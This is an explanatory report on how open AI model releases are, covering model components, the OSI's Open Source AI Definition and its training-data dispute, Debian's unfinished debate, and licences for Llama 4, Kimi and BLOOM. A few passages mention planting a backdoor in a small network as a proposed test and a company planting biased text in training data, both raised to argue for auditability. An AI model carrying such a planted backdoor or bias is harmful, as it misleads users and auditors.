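# What openness means for AI models and why the definition matters for safety oversight

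## The parts of an AI model and what developers release

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on such models. A model's openness is how much of it the developer publishes and what others may do with the published parts. Some developers offer only a website where people type questions. Others publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download, and a few also publish the training text and the programs used for training. Developers have used "open" and "open source" to describe nearly every kind of release beyond a website. This broad usage causes problems for outside researchers, who can check only what they can access, and for lawmakers in the EU and the US, whose rules treat open models more lightly.

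### From raw text to a finished model

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research non-profit. It is a good example because Ai2 published every stage of its development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

Building a model starts with data. Ai2 gathered web pages, academic PDFs and other sources, removed duplicates and cleaned the rest, leaving a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then drew a mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens from the pool for training. A mix can repeat some documents and leave out others, so someone who has only the pool does not know what the model was trained on. The training code consists of the programs that sorted the data and the programs that trained the model. Ai2's also includes a tool for finding test questions that have leaked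 into the data.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them. Training starts with the weights set to more or less random values. The training program compares the model's prediction of each next token in a text with the actual token, then adjusts the weights to make the actual token slightly more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this first phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about six weeks on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips. Two short phases followed, one on selected material such as mathematics and code, the other on long documents. During training, the program saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which let researchers see when the model learned a skill.

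At this point Ai2 had a base model, which continues text competently but makes a poor assistant. Further training on much smaller, purpose-built datasets (fine-tuning) turned it into a usable one. The "Think" version first imitated worked examples with the reasoning written out, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the program rewards good attempts. Ai2 used a similar recipe to make an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. After launching Olmo 3 in November 2025, Ai2 resumed the reinforcement learning on Think for another 21 days, using the same dataset, and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the score on one test of following instructions rose by more than 20 points. "The model" is therefore a series of weight files, and a claim about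 one may not be true of the next.

The final weights can't run without inference code, which splits the user's text into tokens and carries out the arithmetic. People design the architecture, the rules for how information passes from layer to layer, while training sets the weights (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*). A company that sells the model as a product usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its software places ahead of every conversation, and often adds filters on the model's input and output. The weights include neither the system prompt nor the filters, so a person who downloads them gets something different from what a customer uses on the company's website.

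The remaining two parts, the documentation and the licence, are ordinary text. The documentation describes how the developer built and tested the model, and can be anywhere from one page to a hundred pages long. The licence sets the legal terms, and a developer can put different licences on the weights, the code and the data.

### What open source meant for software

The vocabulary of openness comes from ordinary software, where its meaning has been fairly settled for decades. A programmer writes source code, which other programmers can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Users can run the translated version without seeing the source code, but without it, working out what the program does or changing it is slow and difficult.

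The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that users of a program must have: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. These are usually shortened to use, study, modify and share. Studying and changing a program require its source code, which the foundation defines as the form of the program that people prefer for making changes. *The Open Source Definition* (2006), from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard meaning of "open source", defines source code in nearly the same way. It does not accept deliberately obscured code or the half-processed output of other tools. It also does not allow a licence to exclude any group of people or field of work, so a licence that prohibits business use does not qualify.

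Whether software is open, then, depends almost entirely on its source code. Anyone who has the code under a free licence can read the program, change it, rebuild it cheaply and pass on the result.

### Why a learned program fits the idea badly

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and no one can look up in them how the model answers a medical question or when it refuses one. In that respect, weights resemble a compiled program. But developers routinely change weights directly, which they do with compiled software only when they have no better option. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and needs neither the original data nor the original training code. For a hospital that wants a model to write notes in its house style, the weights plus a few thousand sample notes may well be the preferred form for making changes.

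Other changes require more than the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI wanted Kimi K3.1 Pro to be less capable at hacking, so it removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts backed by some 30 governments, cites some evidence that removing harmful examples from training data protects against later hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Filtering the data may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Someone who has only Kimi's weights cannot redo the filtering with a different list or see what Moonshot took out.

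The freedom to study a model likewise depends on which parts the developer releases. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists three main components: training data, weights, and the code for preparing data and training. It argues that weights give some insight into why a model produced an answer, but that a full inspection also requires the code and either the data or a detailed account of it. The OSI based its 2024 definition of Open Source AI on that view, but people who accept all four freedoms still dispute whether an account of the data is enough.

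Rebuilding is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, and that is a small model by current standards. Bengio and colleagues put the figure for leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even with a complete release, therefore, most people have the right to rebuild a model but cannot afford to. The data and code are still useful to them, since they can search a dataset for a particular document without retraining anything. Smaller models are also more affordable to retrain. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models, released on 30 November 2026 with their data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The first and longest phase of training for the smallest takes about a day on a single eight-chip machine.

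### The range of release options

Bengio and colleagues sort releases into seven levels. An API, in the table, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access to the model | Send it requests from their own programs | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
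| API access to fine-tuning | Also train it further, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them on their own machines | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download all three and use them within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download all three and use them for any purpose | Olmicro (Ai2) |

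The examples Flamingo, Midjourney v7, GPT-5 and BLOOM come from the safety report, and none is newer than 2025. The other three models were current in early December 2026. A level describes a release, and readers can infer little from it about the company. OpenAI, for example, keeps its main models closed but published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025.

The single ladder is convenient, but it doesn't separate which parts a developer publishes from the terms of their release. Meta releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without training code, so they belong on the open-weight rung, although the table mentions restrictions only on the rung below. The OECD points out that developers can also open each part to a different degree, for instance by sharing weights with very little documentation. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Nvidia's Nemotron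 models as the prime example of an in-between case, since Nvidia releases a good amount of their data but not all.

Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, as Bengio and colleagues note. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the label often overstates how transparent a release is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the OSI asks for.

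Researchers who test models also use a simpler distinction, between black-box and white-box access. Black-box access, which a website or an ordinary API provides, allows a researcher only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also allows inspecting and changing the weights, so a researcher can follow the model's internal calculations as it answers, or retrain it to see whether it still refuses the same requests. Fine-tuning through an API falls between the two, because the researcher changes the model's behaviour without seeing the weights. A developer can give chosen auditors white-box access before release, so this access does not depend on publishing the weights. It covers only the finished model, and a researcher who has it may still have no training data, training code or earlier checkpoints.

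Publishing weights is also permanent. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists benefits for users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks, and rely on a version that the developer cannot alter or withdraw. This permanence also means that the developer cannot recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous, or restore safeguards that someone has removed.

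### How capable the downloadable models are

Open-weight models are months rather than years behind closed models, so what developers release matters for the oversight of powerful AI. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score on a common index and the release of its weights. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

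The same method gives lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026, so these figures show no clear, steady narrowing. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a wider gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

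Fully open models perform well against open-weight models of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics contest, against 70.9 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3, which also has 32 billion parameters. Qwen is ahead on two of their three coding tests, by 90.2 to 83.3 on the one with the widest gap. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places Kimi in the three-trillion class, roughly ninety times larger than either. The models with a public record of how their developers made them are much smaller than the strongest models that anyone can download, which have no such record.

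Which parts of a model need to be public depends on what a person wants to do. Running a model on a private machine requires the weights, inference code and a licence that permits it. Checking whether the model saw its test questions during training may require the training data, and a regulator deciding whether to exempt a developer from a duty may need something else.

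## Is training data part of the source?

When developers began calling their models open source, there was no agreed view of what counted as a model's source, meaning the form people prefer for making changes. To settle the question, the OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Developers can meet the definition without publishing their training data. Many people in the free-software world think the OSI was wrong to allow this, and their dispute with it is largely about what source code is for.

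### The three requirements

The Open Source Initiative's definition carries over the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. For a machine-learning system, it lists three things that together make up the preferred form for modification, and a developer must release all of them on free terms.

Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must explain where all the data came from, including data that is never shared, what it contains, and how it was obtained, selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list all publicly available data and all data that third parties supply, and explain how to get it. The code requirement covers the complete programs for preparing the data and for training and running the model, including the training settings. The parameters are the model's weights.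 The OSI mentions checkpoints only as something a release might include, so a developer can leave them out.

Under these rules, a company that calls its release "Open Source weights" must provide the same data information and code as one that calls its release an open-source system. An ordinary open-weight model lacks these, so it doesn't qualify as open source, however permissive its licence.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes based on what people can legally do with it.

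| Class of data | What outsiders can do with it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, keep, change and reshare it | The data itself |
| Public | Inspect it for as long as it stays online | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Get it from a third party, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Nothing, for a reason such as personal privacy | A detailed description |

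The rule for open data is stricter here than in the definition itself. Version 1.0 calls for descriptions and lists but doesn't oblige a developer to release data it is free to share. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, also took the stricter line in November 2024. Replying to a critical blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, he wrote that a developer must release all the data it can legally share. A developer who followed only the definition could publish a description and a link instead. The text also doesn't define "unshareable". The OSI gives personal information as an example, but a company could try to apply the word to customer data that it merely wants to keep from competitors.

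### How the OSI wrote and tested it

The OSI describes its drafting method as co-design. Its slides for the OSPO Alliance (2025) mention workshops on five continents and online participants from more than 35 countries. Volunteers identified the components needed to use, study, modify and share an AI system, and the OSI turned their findings into drafts. The data requirement was the most "hotly debated" part, according to Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024). The August 2024 draft referred to recreating an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The final text omits those words, so it no longer specifies what data a skilled person recreating the system is supposed to have.

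Volunteers then tested the draft on real models. Five passed: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from Ai2, Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, came with unsuitable terms, or both. The OSI reviews licences, as it does for software, and leaves others to judge whether a particular model qualifies. It doesn't treat these results as certificates.

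The fairness of the process is also disputed. In *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the OSI's forum, Sam Johnston says he transcribed 18 of the OSI's public town-hall meetings and found steady dissent over the data from the first one onwards. He says a plain count of the volunteers' votes favoured requiring training data, and that the organisers later called the votes neither scientific nor representative. He concluded that the OSI had decided the matter in advance, under the influence of its corporate sponsors. The OSI says the volunteers thought the code for training and data processing was more important for modification than the data, and that tests on real models supported this view.

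Another forum participant accused the OSI of letting Meta employees cancel out other people's voices. Schneier said more broadly that industry seemed to have co-opted the OSI, and Maffulli replied that corporations like Meta vehemently oppose the definition. Meta's own Llama 2 didn't meet the definition, so it's hard to believe the company got the text it wanted. That doesn't settle whether the OSI counted the votes fairly, but the answer wouldn't affect the case for or against data information.

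### The OSI's argument

The OSI argues, roughly, that source is the preferred form for making modifications, and that people modify a trained model mainly through its weights, with the help of training code, and rarely by going back to the original data. Developers also can't legally share some kinds of data. The OSI concludes that requiring the data would exclude whole fields from open source over something most people who modify models don't use, and that a detailed description can stand in for it.

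Critics have attacked every step. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that supports free-software projects, objected that the definition erodes the meaning of "open source", in an essay shared in the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024). The more detailed objections come from the OSI's forum and from Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system. Debian's guidelines were the basis for the original Open Source Definition.

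### What source code is for

In Debian's 2025 mailing-list thread *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, one developer accepts that source must be the preferred form for modification but thinks it should also let people audit a program and see how its makers put it together. The developer writes that weights are good enough for some modifications but don't show how the model was built or what choices went into labelling the data. For example, a company might train a model to speak well of its own products. Someone with the training data might find the planted text and, if the model is small, rebuild the model without the bias. Doing this with only the weights would take much harder reverse engineering.

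The OSI accepts that training data matters for studying a model, but argues that a definition only sets minimum requirements. It says the Open Source Definition made it possible for software developers to make their builds reproducible or fully transparent but never required it, and that other bodies are free to ask for more.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. In ordinary software, programmers edit the same file that auditors read, so a test based on modification also protected the freedom to study. With a model, the materials needed for modification differ from those needed for study. The OSI promises both freedoms but has kept a test designed for modification, so it has to rely on data information to support study.

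### What people change when they change a model

Schneier argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data is how the network gets programmed. A definition that lets developers withhold the data therefore makes no sense, he says.

The OSI rejects the comparison. People write the Linux kernel line by line, and anyone can reliably rebuild it from that code. A model acquires its behaviour during training, in ways its makers can't fully predict or repeat. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* backs the OSI on similar grounds, arguing that a model has no human-written form. Even the Free Software Foundation (FSF) agrees on this point. In slides from February 2025, Kooyman states on the foundation's behalf that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code. But Kooyman also concludes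 that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. The FSF bases this on the freedoms to study and modify, without calling the data source code. If that argument works, the OSI is wrong about the data even if it is right, against Schneier, that the data isn't source code.

A more useful question is which modifications count. In one Debian (2025) exchange, a participant argued that the original data is needed to recreate a language model but not to modify it, so a programmer on a desert island would be better off with the weights than without them. Someone replied that the same is true of any proprietary program. Having something useful is nearly always better than having nothing, and Debian has never used usefulness as its test of freedom.

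Some changes to a model clearly require its training data. A researcher on the OSI forum gave the example of someone who alters a model's training code and gets a better model. If the training data is different too, nobody can tell whether the new code or the new data caused the improvement. In Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed a harsher test. Zhou would plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers) in a small neural network, then invite people who regard weights as the preferred form for modifying a model to remove it by editing the weights directly. Zhou was announcing the demonstration and had no result to report yet.

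The OSI doesn't seem to think the weights are enough, because its rules also require training code. Its reasons are that training programs, unlike compilers, are not standardised, and that nobody could fork a model (start an independent version of it) without them. But training code is mostly useful to people who want to train again, and they need data. The OSI's answer is that they can retrain on the public part of the original data, or replace what the developer couldn't share with records of their own. That is a real freedom, and open-weight models don't offer it. However, retraining this way produces a related model, and doesn't help someone who wants to correct the existing one by changing a small part of its training data.

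### Data that developers may not share

Few critics deny that some data has to stay private. Medical records are the standard example, and the OSI adds Indigenous knowledge, which often has protections that don't fit open licences. Copyright is the larger problem in practice, because laws that permit training on a work often don't permit distributing copies of it. The rules also vary by country. One forum participant noted that Japanese law has allowed training on web material without a licence since 2009, and another argued in *Training data access* that a duty to supply the data would remove the benefit of such exceptions. The OSI thinks a definition limited to open data would confine Open Source AI to a tiny niche.

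Critics dispute the conclusion. Schneier concedes the medical point but asks why such models can't just be called "open weights". The FSF similarly won't call a machine-learning application free unless all its training data respects the four freedoms, FOSS Force reports. Even if a developer has sound moral reasons for withholding patient data, the FSF would still call the application nonfree, though it adds that using it might be "ethically excusable" for work as vital as diagnosing disease. The component software would have to be free, and users would need the model in a form that supports further training, retraining from scratch, or both.

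A defender of the OSI, writing in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, read this as an admission of a grey area and said that the FSF had not unequivocally demanded the data. Later sources weigh against that reading. Kooyman's slides explicitly call for the data, and in 2026 the FSF listed "complete training inputs" among the things users need to control their computing, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

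Schneier's suggestion also has a drawback, because it would give a medical model with complete code and a thorough account of its data the same name as a bare file of weights. Several forum participants wanted two labels instead, one for models with open data and a lesser one for the rest, like the GNU project's full and "lesser" software licences. A Japanese participant thought it unfair for a model built on fully published datasets to share a label with one whose developer had disclosed only the minimum, but the OSI kept a single label.

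Johnston proposed a different compromise in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*. He would have the OSI require the training data, but accept data that anyone can obtain, even without an open licence. His example is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages whose copyright belongs to others. This would solve most of the copyright problem. It would also help in a case that baffled another participant. In that case, a developer publishes everything except some satellite images, which it has no right to redistribute but users can download free from a government server. A supporter of the compromise warned that Debian still couldn't host such data, because public access doesn't include the right to redistribute it.

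Johnston's rule would still exclude patient records and data licensed from commercial picture libraries. He would welcome the second exclusion, because he expects such licences to be so expensive that open source's promise not to discriminate against any group of people or field of work would become meaningless. The remaining disagreement is therefore smaller than the rhetoric makes it seem. It is about whether a model that depends on data that is private or for sale should have the same name as one that doesn't.

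### Whether a description can replace the data

The OSI compares obtainable training data to a part that someone building an open hardware design has to buy. An article on All Things Open cites the GNU General Public License, the best-known free-software licence, as a precedent. The licence requires complete source code, except for standard components that come with the user's operating system. A programmer can build the program without the source code for those components because they are already on the machine. The precedent is weak because training data is specific to one model and nobody already has it.

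Johnston's main example, OpenAI's speech transcription system Whisper, does not meet the OSI's final definition. OpenAI published Whisper's weights and code under a standard open-source licence but disclosed very little about the recordings it learned from. Johnston called it exactly the kind of model the OSI wanted to certify, but he also pointed out that the code for collecting and preparing the data was missing. The final definition requires both that code and a complete description of the data. Data information is a demanding standard when developers take it seriously. The Mozilla survey found no data recipe in any of sixteen notable releases, which suggests that few do.

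It is hard to check whether a developer has described its training data well enough for others to build a "substantially equivalent" model. The OSI sets no threshold for equivalence and doesn't say whether a rebuilt model must match the original's test scores, refusals, or biases. The OSI also stresses that developers struggle to repeat their own training runs. If someone follows the description and gets a different model, they can't easily tell whether the developer left something out or the training run just produced a different result. Since the OSI reviews only legal documents, no official body decides whether a description is detailed enough.

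### Terms that the OSI approves

Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, criticises the definition's wording on licensing rather than its treatment of data. The definition requires code to come under "OSI-approved licenses", and data information and parameters under "OSI-approved terms". In *Open Source When We Say So*, Mitchell observes that requiring OSI approval is different from requiring open-source terms.

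A software licence that grants all the freedoms is an open-source licence whether or not the OSI has looked at it, because the Open Source Definition doesn't mention the OSI. The OSI has declined to approve some licences that met its definition because they duplicated popular ones. But if someone wrote a new licence for neural networks that covered code, weights and data and let everyone do whatever they like, a model under that licence would not be Open Source AI until the OSI approved the licence. Mitchell concludes that the OSI has made its own authority part of the term's meaning, perhaps without noticing.

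The OSI explains in its FAQ that it wrote "terms" rather than "licences" for the weights because courts have not settled whether copyright covers them, so a licence may be the wrong instrument. Any terms it approves must still guarantee the four freedoms. The uncertainty over copyright is a fair reason to choose "terms", but Mitchell objects to the word "approved". Needing the OSI's approval will cause few developers trouble as long as they use familiar licences. It would matter more if a government wrote the OSI's definition into law, because a private organisation would then decide who got the benefit.

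### Debian's unfinished debate

The question is a practical one for Debian, which ships software to users and has to decide where each package goes in its archive. The "main" section takes only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines. In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed that models released under a free licence, but without the original training data or training program, do not meet these guidelines. Eight developers seconded the proposal, which appears in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025). An appendix acknowledged that a model could satisfy the OSI's definition and still fail the proposal's test.

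Much of the resistance was practical. One Debian developer pointed out that Debian's main section already contained trained networks without their training data, including ones that read scanned text, produce speech, play board games and recognise images. Removing them could break accessibility features for users who hadn't enabled the non-free section. The developer also compared weights to firmware, the software built into devices, for which Debian already has a separate section. Weights affect the result of a calculation, but they typically can't run arbitrary instructions on the user's computer.

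Stefano Zacchiroli, in the thread *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), doubted that excluding the models would make anyone freer. He expected that users would get them anyway, probably by automatic download, and that Debian's volunteers would have more work and offer worse security. Thorsten Glaser wanted a stricter rule than Zhou's. His counter-proposal to Debian (2025) would require training to happen while Debian built the package, or to be repeatable enough for a separate attempt to produce the same model.

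Debian never voted on the proposal. Zhou withdrew it on 8 May 2025, writing that people had had too little time to prepare alternatives and that nobody had yet scanned the archive to see which packages the rule would affect. Sam Hartman, who had sponsored a rival option, withdrew it the same day in *Withdrawing my option* (2025). Under Debian's rules, a resolution lapses once its supporters have withdrawn every option. Another developer, Russ Allbery, supported the decision to withdraw and wrote on the Debian list that members, himself included, were realising they hadn't thought the matter through as well as they had believed.

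The question was still open that November, when the Debian developer Pappacoda (2025) described old practice as under discussion in the talk *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet*. The talk cited GNU Backgammon, a game that Debian had shipped with neural-network weights long before people worried about their source. Debian's vote on AI in August 2026 was about whether contributors may use AI tools in their work. Help Net Security reported the result in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. The project therefore has no formal position on models without training data, although both sides of the wider argument sometimes appeal to its principles.

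### Patient records, lost web pages and a costly rebuild

If a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its patients' records and publishes the weights, all the code and a full description of the records, but not the records themselves, the model meets the OSI's definition. This is the kind of case the OSI had most in mind. Another hospital can arrange its own records in the same structure and train a counterpart. That model may be good, but it can't serve as a check on the first because it learned from different patients. If the original does badly on a rare condition, the second hospital can look up the reported number of patients with that condition, but it can't look for mislabelled cases among them. The FSF would call the model nonfree but possibly excusable, Schneier would call it open weights, and Zhou's proposal would have kept it out of Debian's main section. All of them would let a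 doctor use the model, but they disagree about whether its name should make clear that the training data is missing.

Web pages pose a different problem, because a developer who complies on the day of release may be unable to a year later. The OSI acknowledges that public data decays as links die. It relies on data information to guard against this, and calls on communities to develop standards and tools for preservation. Johnston thinks a model should stop counting as compliant as soon as its data disappears, as he says a Linux distribution would if the server hosting its source code went down. He proposes a machine-readable list of the data with digital fingerprints, and a service that keeps checking whether all the data is still available.

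Johnston's rule would be awkward in practice because a stranger who took down a website could change the status of a model that thousands of people had already built on. But the OSI's more lenient reading leaves the user with a list of dead addresses, and the definition doesn't say when compliance should be tested. Under either reading, the fingerprints would help a researcher confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, though they can't recover a lost page. Outsiders are also far better off if the developer trained on a dated snapshot from Common Crawl, which has archived the web regularly since 2008, than if the developer gathered live pages and kept no copy.

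Allbery was reluctant to make any exception for developers who deliberately destroy their training data. Zacchiroli agreed, but asked the Debian list whether developers are less at fault if they would gladly share the data but can't because its licensing is unclear. The OSI's text has no rule about keeping data, so a developer could write a complete description, delete all the data and still comply with the wording.

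Cost doesn't disqualify a model under the definition either, so one with a flawless data description could qualify even if rebuilding it would cost millions of dollars, as it would for the larger Olmo 3. The definition requires the person rebuilding the model to be skilled, but the OSI doesn't mention money. This is consistent with software licences, which never guaranteed a cheap rebuild. But in the 1980s one programmer could write a useful free program alone, and according to an appendix to the Debian proposal, individual volunteers can't do the same with a large model. A Debian (2025) contributor calculated that even fairly trivial models take dozens of hours on a graphics processor, which is too long for a routine package build.

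The high cost of building a model limits the usefulness of data information more than that of the data itself. Someone who has the data can search it, count things in it and test the developer's statements about it on an ordinary computer. Someone who has only a description can test much less. The decisive check is to build a system from the description and see whether it is equivalent, which almost nobody can afford to do. For the largest models, outsiders therefore have to trust in practice that "a skilled person can build" an equivalent system.

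### The OSI's position in 2026

In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) still accepted a detailed account of the training data in place of the data itself. To illustrate what Open Source AI makes possible, it cited a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. The OSI itself says that work relied on the full dataset and on checkpoints. Its definition requires neither, so the example supports fully open models more than it supports Open Source AI as the OSI defines it.

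There are signs that the wording could change. In November 2024, Maffulli invited suggestions for future versions, provided that they left room for medical data. Two years after the release, the OSI held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future, which it announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). Its website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December 2026, when the OSI posted *ATO 2026* (2026), a talk on the state of open-source AI.

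## Open weights and licence restrictions

The dispute over training data makes little practical difference for most downloadable models, because their developers publish the weights and little else. The licence terms of these releases still differ a great deal. Calling them all "open" conflates whether outsiders can get the weights with what the licence lets them do with them.

How much a developer releases and what the licence permits vary independently. Stanford CRFM (2024), a research centre, listed models that had no acceptable-use policy, meaning no list of forbidden uses. The developer of one had released its data, code and weights, but under a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use. Another came as weights alone, from which a researcher would learn less, but its MIT licence permits almost any use, including commercial use.

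Even a single company's models can have different kinds of licence. Baseten, a model-hosting company, points out that Meta released its Muse Glimmer model under the standard Apache 2.0 licence but writes a custom licence for each version of Llama. In October 2026 Meta added another custom licence for a much larger model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

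### MIT and Apache 2.0

MIT and Apache 2.0 are ordinary software licences that AI developers have adopted. The MIT wording, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces, lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the work "without restriction", provided they keep the copyright notice. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025. Apache 2.0 adds an explicit patent licence, which ends if the user sues over patents in the work.

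All four freedoms remain as legal permissions, but permission to study a model doesn't supply the data or training code that a full study might need. The MIT licence is also a slightly awkward fit for weights, because it covers "software and associated documentation files" and weights are not obviously either. Muse Glimmer may be less free than its Apache 2.0 licence suggests, because Baseten describes it as also subject to a usage policy. If that policy binds users, it restricts some of what the licence permits.

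### Llama 4

The best-known restriction in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires a company to ask Meta for a separate licence if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 4's release on 5 April 2025. Meta may refuse for any reason. A company that grows past 700 million later keeps its rights, so in effect the clause excludes a fixed handful of Meta's largest rivals. The clause goes back to Llama 2 in 2023, when Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out competitors.

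Everyone else has to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the licence. The policy bans many uses that are crimes, such as fraud and human trafficking, but also some that are legal in most places, including military work and operating critical infrastructure. For example, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, even if a government has certified the company to run critical infrastructure.

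The policy also forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures. On a plain reading, this covers a safety researcher who fine-tunes the model to test how easily its refusals can be removed. Meta invites researchers to contact it about prohibited uses and decides case by case.

Developers in the EU get the fewest rights. Meta does not give people domiciled in the EU, or companies with their principal place of business there, the basic rights to use, copy and modify Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. All the Llama 4 models that Meta published are multimodal, so the exclusion covers every one of them. The Decoder reports that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act.

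According to Meta's FAQ, a person who lives in the EU and works for an American company may use the model at work, but not for a personal project. The American company may have developers in its EU office work on the model and may sell the product to Europeans, but a separate affiliate based in the EU may not take part in the development.

People the licence covers may modify and distribute Llama 4. They must include the licence, display "Built with Llama", and begin the name of any model they distribute with "Llama" if they used Llama or its output to train it. Before version 3.1, Meta did not allow them to train other models on Llama's output. The licence therefore lets them modify and share the model under conditions, and study it subject to the ban on removing safeguards, but it does not give them the freedom to use it for whatever purpose they choose.

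Muse Spark Open's licence follows the same pattern (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). It has an acceptable-use policy and a "Built with Muse" label, and companies that make more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence to deploy the model. Far more companies make that much than have 700 million users.

### Kimi

Moonshot AI's licences have become stricter over time. For Kimi K2, it added one condition to the MIT licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". ScanCode LicenseDB still classes the modified licence as permissive.

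Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a stricter clause, quoted by Willison (2026), for companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or anything derived from it, commercially. K2's licence applied the same dollar figure to monthly revenue and required only a label from companies that exceeded it. IntuitionLabs notes that K3's condition doesn't apply to internal use, so a bank could run the model for its own staff without signing an agreement. The latest model, K3.1 Pro, has its own licence, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists under the model's name.

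The K3 clause has a commercial purpose. The technology blog Interconnected argues that Moonshot almost certainly needs other companies' servers to meet demand, and that the clause lets it collect part of their revenue. The blog also warns that the clause creates a new regulatory risk for both Moonshot and large American hosts. Hosts could previously download a Kimi model without dealing with Moonshot, but a large American host now needs an agreement with the Chinese company.

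K3's terms preserve all four freedoms for most people. But a large hosting business needs permission to use the model commercially, so the licence fails the open-source test, which doesn't allow restrictions on particular kinds of business. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

### BLOOM

BigScience, the research collaboration that released BLOOM in 2022, wrote a Responsible AI License (RAIL) for it. The licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, including commercially, but forbids 13 uses. For example, users may not use BLOOM to give medical advice or interpret medical results, to help police predict who will commit a crime, or to generate text for publication without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a model derived from it must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

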